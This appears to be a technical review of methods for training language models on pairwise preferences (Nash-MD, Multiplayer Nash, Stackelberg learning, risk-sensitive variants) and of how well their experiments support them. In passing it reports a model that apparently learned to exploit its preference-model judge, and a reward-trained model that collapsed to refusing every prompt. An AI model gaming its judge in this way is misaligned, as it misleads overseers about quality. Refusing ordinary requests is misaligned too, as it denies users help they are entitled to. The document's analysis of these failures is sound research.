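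To test the reply directly, researchers would need several good answers to each prompt and the same people judging every pair. Repeating each comparison on another day, with the display order reversed, would help separate stable preferences from unstable answers, and response times would help classify doubtful cases. Detecting a 60% majority four times out of five, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, would take about 200 people per pair, and detecting a 55% majority would take nearly 800. Six answers per prompt make 15 pairs, so 200 people would make 3,000 judgements on each prompt before any repeats.

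The most useful measurement would be how badly the highest-scoring answer loses to its strongest rival. One group of judges should identify that rival and another should measure the margin, because picking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the defeat. A score would be good enough for most purposes if these defeats were rarely worse than 52% to 48%, but not if they were often 60% to 40%, whether the cause was a cycle or a badly fitted score.

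## Experiments: training language models on general preferences

As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes, developers usually train a language model to imitate expert answers first, then collect a large batch of comparisons and use them to fit a reward model or to run direct preference optimization. They rarely train the model one comparison at a time. People or other language models may judge the comparisons.

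The algorithms in the proofs choose each comparison based on earlier results and compare the same options many times, whereas language-model datasets spread their comparisons over thousands of prompts. The elimination algorithm RR-DB needed about 1,230 comparisons to settle a single 60–40 preference. At that rate, the 92,820 training comparisons in one summarisation dataset would be enough to settle about 75 pairs. Training works only because a neural network applies what it learns from one pair of texts to others. The experiments below test a narrower idea, that training on win rates produces a better language model than training on scores. They don't compute confidence sets or eliminate answers.

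### A pairwise model against a reward model

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a preference model and a reward model to the same human judgements of summaries. The preference model takes a text with two summaries and returns the probability that the first summary is better. The reward model takes one summary at a time and returns a score, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a probability. Both had three billion parameters. At its best, the preference model agreed with the human choice in about 78% of test cases, and the reward model in about 76%. Increasing the preference model to 11 billion parameters brought little improvement.

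This comparison is well controlled, but the difference is small. Ye and colleagues found a larger difference of seven points, but only on reasoning problems. Neither result shows that people's preferences violate the reward assumption, because reading two answers side by side may make errors easier to spot. This could be checked by fitting a single score per answer to the pairwise model's predictions. If those scores predicted new human choices as well as the pairwise model does, the advantage would come from reading the answers together.

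### Training by mirror descent

Munos and colleagues then trained a summariser to approach the equilibrium of the penalised game. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, which here means multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate. With step size s and penalty strength 1/η, each step first blends the current policy π with the reference model π₀:

π_mix(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−s/η) · π₀(a)^(s/η).

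It then favours answers that do well against the blend:

π_next(a) ∝ π_mix(a) · exp(s P(a, π_mix)).

INPO uses nearly the same update but measures win rates against the current policy. A policy that trains only against itself may cycle around the equilibrium without converging. Munos and colleagues prove that, with the blended opponent and step sizes that shrink suitably, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8η²/(T+1) after T steps. The learner can therefore keep only the latest policy instead of storing and averaging all the earlier ones.

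The theorem offers little assurance about the actual experiment, where η was 125 and training ran for 10,000 steps. The bound is then 12.5, which leaves room for a policy very different from the equilibrium. The program also couldn't calculate the exact update, because there are too many possible summaries. It drew one summary from the current model and one from a blend, asked the preference model to compare them, and adjusted the probability of the first summary in proportion to

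P(a,b) − 1/2 − log[π(a)/π₀(a)]/η.

Blending the two models' predictions for whole summaries is also impractical, so the program blended them one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. The weight on the reference model, β, became a separate setting. With β = 0 the model trains against itself, and with β = 1 it always trains against the starting model.

### The 59.8% win rate

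The comparison model learned from the reward model through reinforcement learning. It started from the same point and also trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2, a much larger language model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match between two models.

| Weight β on the starting model | Wins against the reward-trained model | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
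| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The often-quoted win rate of 59.8% comes from the best of six blends, which average 48.3%. The margin of error is about 2.3 points, so noise in the judging doesn't explain the gap. But the win rate falls, rises and falls again as β increases from 0.125 to 0.5, for no obvious reason. Differences between training runs could produce jumps of that size. Munos and colleagues say that they did not set out to show that either approach is superior.

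The self-play result is more informative about the reward assumption. The self-play model learned from the pairwise preference model, yet it only tied with the reward-trained model. Replacing the reward model therefore made no visible difference until the researchers also changed the opponent.

Beating the starting model is a poor measure of success. The model trained with β = 1 beat it 94.3% of the time but lost to the reward-trained model in 85% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues suspect that the β = 1 model had learned to exploit how the preference model scores responses against one particular opponent.

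The choice of judge mattered even more. When the preference model used in training acted as judge, with the penalties included in the score, self-play scored 74.1% against the reward-trained model, compared with 48.9% when PaLM 2 was the judge. The penalties may account for part of the difference, because they count against whichever model has moved further from the starting point. Training also teaches a model to produce summaries that its judge wrongly prefers, and the same judge can't detect those errors afterwards. No human raters compared the final summaries.

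*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Munos, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extended Nash-MD to conversations with several turns. In a test environment with an explicit reward, the extended algorithm performed as well as one that learned from the reward directly. Comparisons can therefore be a sufficient training signal, but this environment had no cyclic preferences, so it did not test whether a general preference method can benefit from handling them.

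### From self-play to several opponents

Several self-play methods followed in 2024. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, show that one formula covers most of them. Given a winning answer w and a losing answer l, each method pushes

log[π(w)/π(l)] − Σ λ_j log[π_j(w)/π_j(l)]

towards a target, where the π_j are the opponents and the λ_j are their weights. Direct preference optimization has the reference model as its only opponent and an infinite target, so it always pushes the two answers further apart. IPO keeps that opponent but sets a finite target. SPIN and DNO replace the reference model with the latest version of the model itself. SPPO does the same, with a target that depends on how far an answer's estimated win rate is from one half. INPO uses both the latest version and the reference model.

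Multiplayer Nash adds older versions of the model as opponents, to keep training from overreacting to the latest one. In this formula, however, a weighted sum of log-probabilities is the logarithm of a single blended policy, up to a constant that cancels between w and l. Several opponents therefore act like one smoothed opponent, much as in Nash-MD.

The experiment started from Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-following model with nine billion parameters, and ran for three rounds, with new answers generated in each. GPT-5-mini judged the results on three benchmarks. Two of them report win rates, and the third, MT-Bench, gives a rating out of 10.

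| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| Direct preference optimization | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer Nash | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

Multiplayer Nash came first on all three benchmarks, but its lead over INPO on AlpacaEval 2 was only 1.2 points. That benchmark has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. The 4.2-point lead on Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, is better evidence of an improvement.

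As in the experiment by Nan and colleagues, a reward model supplied the training preferences, so none of this improvement can come from modelling cycles. The comparison with INPO tests a different choice of opponents.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version in which each of three players had its own reward model. These players did better than the single-reward version on MT-Bench, did worse on Arena-Hard, and had mixed results on AlpacaEval 2. The proof of convergence doesn't cover this version, because the game is no longer symmetric when players have different preferences.

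The paper's claims about reasoning have much weaker support. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Multiplayer Nash scored 3.33% and the competing methods scored zero, but the competition has 30 problems, so the difference is one correct answer. Multiplayer Nash also averaged 71.1 across seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, against 70.7 for direct preference optimization. Without GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, direct preference optimization is ahead, 77.6 to 77.4.

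### Letting one player answer second

Stackelberg learning, from Pásztor and colleagues, changes the game. A *Leader* gives an answer, then a *Follower* sees it and tries to improve on it, so the Leader learns to give answers that are hard to beat. In the earlier cycle, in which groups of 40%, 35% and 25% of people ranked three answers differently, the Leader gives answer 1 because its worst defeat, 60% to 40%, is the narrowest. The von Neumann winner would draw the three answers at random with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, so a user who wants consistent behaviour may prefer the Leader.

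The Follower can also help a user who rejects the first answer. Suppose the three groups are equally large and each user wants the answer at the top of their own ranking. Three independent draws from an equal mixture include that answer 70% of the time. A Leader's answer followed by two Follower replies always includes it, because each reply moves one step around the cycle. A program that never repeated an answer would do just as well in this example, so evidence that the Follower does better has to come from experiments.

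In the first experiment, the training signal did contain cycles. Pásztor and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They fitted a separate reward model to each quality and let the five models vote between answers, with the complexity and verbosity models favouring simpler and shorter ones. Each reward model's preferences were consistent, but the majority's could cycle. Starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, they trained one model on the average of the five rewards, one with Nash-MD and one with the Stackelberg method. They then used the same five reward models to judge the results.

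| Model | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 59.3% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% |

This win for general preferences is less clear than it looks, because the reward-trained model had collapsed to giving the same reply to every prompt, an apology for being unable to discuss politics. Because the reply was short and simple, it won 89% of comparisons on complexity and 85% on verbosity, but it won only 32% on helpfulness. Averaged over the five votes, it still beat real answers from the starting model. The researchers had chosen each method's settings by its score against the starting model, so their selection rule could not detect the failure.

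The table therefore shows that two preference-trained models beat a broken baseline, according to voters that overrate refusals. The comparison also changes two things at once: whether the model is trained on a reward, and how the qualities are combined. The reward-trained model maximised an average of scores, in which large gains on two qualities can outweigh losses on three, while the other models maximised votes. A reward can also be based on votes, for example by scoring each answer on its win rate against the starting model's answers. That baseline would have been a fairer test of whether cycles matter.

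The evidence that the Follower learned to revise answers is stronger. Its revisions beat the starting model's answers in 80% of comparisons, Nash-MD's in 60% and the Leader's in 61%. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, the revisions won only 49% of the time. Training a model to revise therefore worked better than just asking it to. However, revision requires a second answer for every prompt, and the same flawed voters judged the results.

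In a larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned only from example answers. The training preferences came from a better judge, a 70-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly. The researchers evaluated the trained model on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a required format, and on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rate corrects for the AlpacaEval judge's bias towards long answers.

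| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The new method beats direct preference optimization only after the correction for length, and the Leader's advantage is then less than two points. The Follower complied with fewer explicit instructions than the starting model did. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be responsible, since the untrained model also did worse when they asked it to revise an answer. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of dropping the reward assumption, because the two methods used different training data. The model trained by direct preference optimization learned from answers and judgements from leading commercial models, while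 the Stackelberg model was trained on its own newly generated answers.

### Guarding against the worst cases

A win rate is an average, so it can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose answer A beats each opponent 60% of the time, while answer B always beats 60% of opponents and always loses to the rest. Both have a 60% win rate. But against the quarter of opponents where each answer does worst, A still wins 60% of the time and B never wins.

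In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average in Nash learning with risk measures, which give more weight to bad outcomes. One measure averages only over the share of opponents against which the model does worst, as in the example. Another, the entropic measure, includes every opponent but gives heavy losses extra weight. The researchers prove that a single model can still learn by playing against itself, as long as the penalty for moving away from the reference model is strong enough compared with the effect of the risk measure.

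*Learning from Pairwise Preferences Without a Reward Model* tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and harm. An answer counted as a win only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. The opponents were the starting model at five levels of randomness and three models from other families. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of comparisons and its ordinary counterpart won 27.1%.

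That figure comes from only about a dozen prompts, since the test used 100, and the paper reports spreads of about ten points around both numbers. On the worst quarter of prompts, the best of five risk-sensitive versions gained 5.0 points on average across four groups of prompts, while the other four versions gained between 0.2 and 2.0 points. The training rule also guards against a different risk from the one tested, since it gives weight to the opponents that do best on a given prompt, whereas the test measures results on the prompts where the model does worst.

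All the trained competitors in these comparisons used Nash-style methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward-trained model would have been less reliable. The experiment does address the earlier objection that win rates ignore how much is at stake, but mainly through the separate safety rating, because the preference function still counts a dangerous answer as one lost comparison.

### Where do the gains come from?

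Together, these experiments change several things besides the reward assumption.

| Experiment | Source of training preferences | Could they cycle? | Judge at the end | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | pairwise model | yes | PaLM 2 | reward-trained model |
| Online learning (Ye and colleagues) | pairwise model | yes | GPT-4 | models trained on a fixed dataset |
| Multiplayer Nash | reward model | no | GPT-5-mini | other preference methods |
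| Stackelberg, small model | five reward models voting | yes | the same five models | collapsed reward-trained model |
| Stackelberg, larger model | pairwise model | yes | GPT-4 | model trained on other data |

The results from Ye and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of dropping the reward assumption from the effect of fresh data. On their fixed dataset, IPO, which drops the Bradley–Terry formula, did no better than direct preference optimization, while fresh answers and a better way of choosing the second answer together nearly doubled the win rate. IPO trains against a fixed opponent, so it isn't a full test of general preferences. Still, self-play tied with reward training in the summarisation experiment, which also suggests that dropping the reward assumption made little difference.

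There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Munos and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers are in the training data. The scores are fitted to match each answer's average win rate against those answers. In the three-option matrix from Bengs and colleagues, option 1 narrowly beats both others, but option 2 always beats option 3. If the data contain equal numbers of each, option 2 gets the highest score. If the language model then improves and gives option 3 less often, with options 1 and 2 still equally common, option 1 gets the highest score once option 3 makes up less than 10% of the answers. The original reward model would then be out of date, and fresh comparisons would correct it.

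The same result implies that ideal self-play doesn't need a general preference model. Self-play uses only each answer's average win rate against the current policy. A Bradley–Terry model refitted in every round, with plenty of comparisons between the current policy's own answers, gives exactly the same averages, even when preferences cycle. The two methods would therefore make the same updates. The advantage of a general preference model in this setting is that it can remain accurate as the answers change, while a reward model has to be refitted. In practice this advantage is limited, because a preference model trained on poor answers may also be inaccurate on good ones.

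The way researchers measure success also favours training on win rates, whether or not preferences cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Answers 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. A policy that gives answer 1 two thirds of the time and answer 2 one third of the time has an average reward of 0.73, while one that always gives answer 3 has a reward of 0.69. But the second policy wins 50.5% of comparisons with the first, so a benchmark that counts wins will rank it higher despite its lower average reward.

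A cleaner experiment would train four language models from the same starting point, two with a pairwise preference model as the judge and two with a reward model whose scores are converted into win probabilities. In each pair, one judge would stay fixed and the other would be refitted to fresh comparisons every round, with the same total number of labels for all four. If fresh data explain the gains, the two refitted judges should produce equally good language models. If the pairwise form itself matters, it should help whether the judge is fixed or refitted. People who had no part in the training should compare the final answers. Detecting a true win rate of 52% with 80% power would take about 4,900 comparisons.

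### Choosing which answers to compare

The researchers didn't choose comparisons by uncertainty in any of the training runs described here, so the results don't show how many labels that would save. In the small Stackelberg experiment, for example, each of the 1,000 updates used 32 prompts, and the voters judged all 32,000 pairs. Extra comparisons are easy to get when the judge is a program. The researchers had already used the expensive human labels, which came from existing datasets, to fit the judge.

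Nan and colleagues ran the closest test on a language model, using a method that approximates a search for uncertain answers. But they gave the competing methods the same number of prompts and compared the final scores, so they measured quality rather than the number of queries saved. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues saved queries by choosing pairs carefully, but only in a simulated control task whose judge followed a reward.

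To measure how many human labels this saves on a language model, researchers could count the labels needed to reach a target score, once with pairs chosen by uncertainty and once with pairs drawn at random from the same answers. They should choose pairs on which plausible preference models disagree, rather than pairs with predictions near 50%. If five fitted models all predict 50%, another label will probably change them little, but if their predictions range from 20% to 80%, the label helps to show which of them are wrong. In a large batch, the most uncertain pairs may also be nearly identical, which would make most of their labels redundant.
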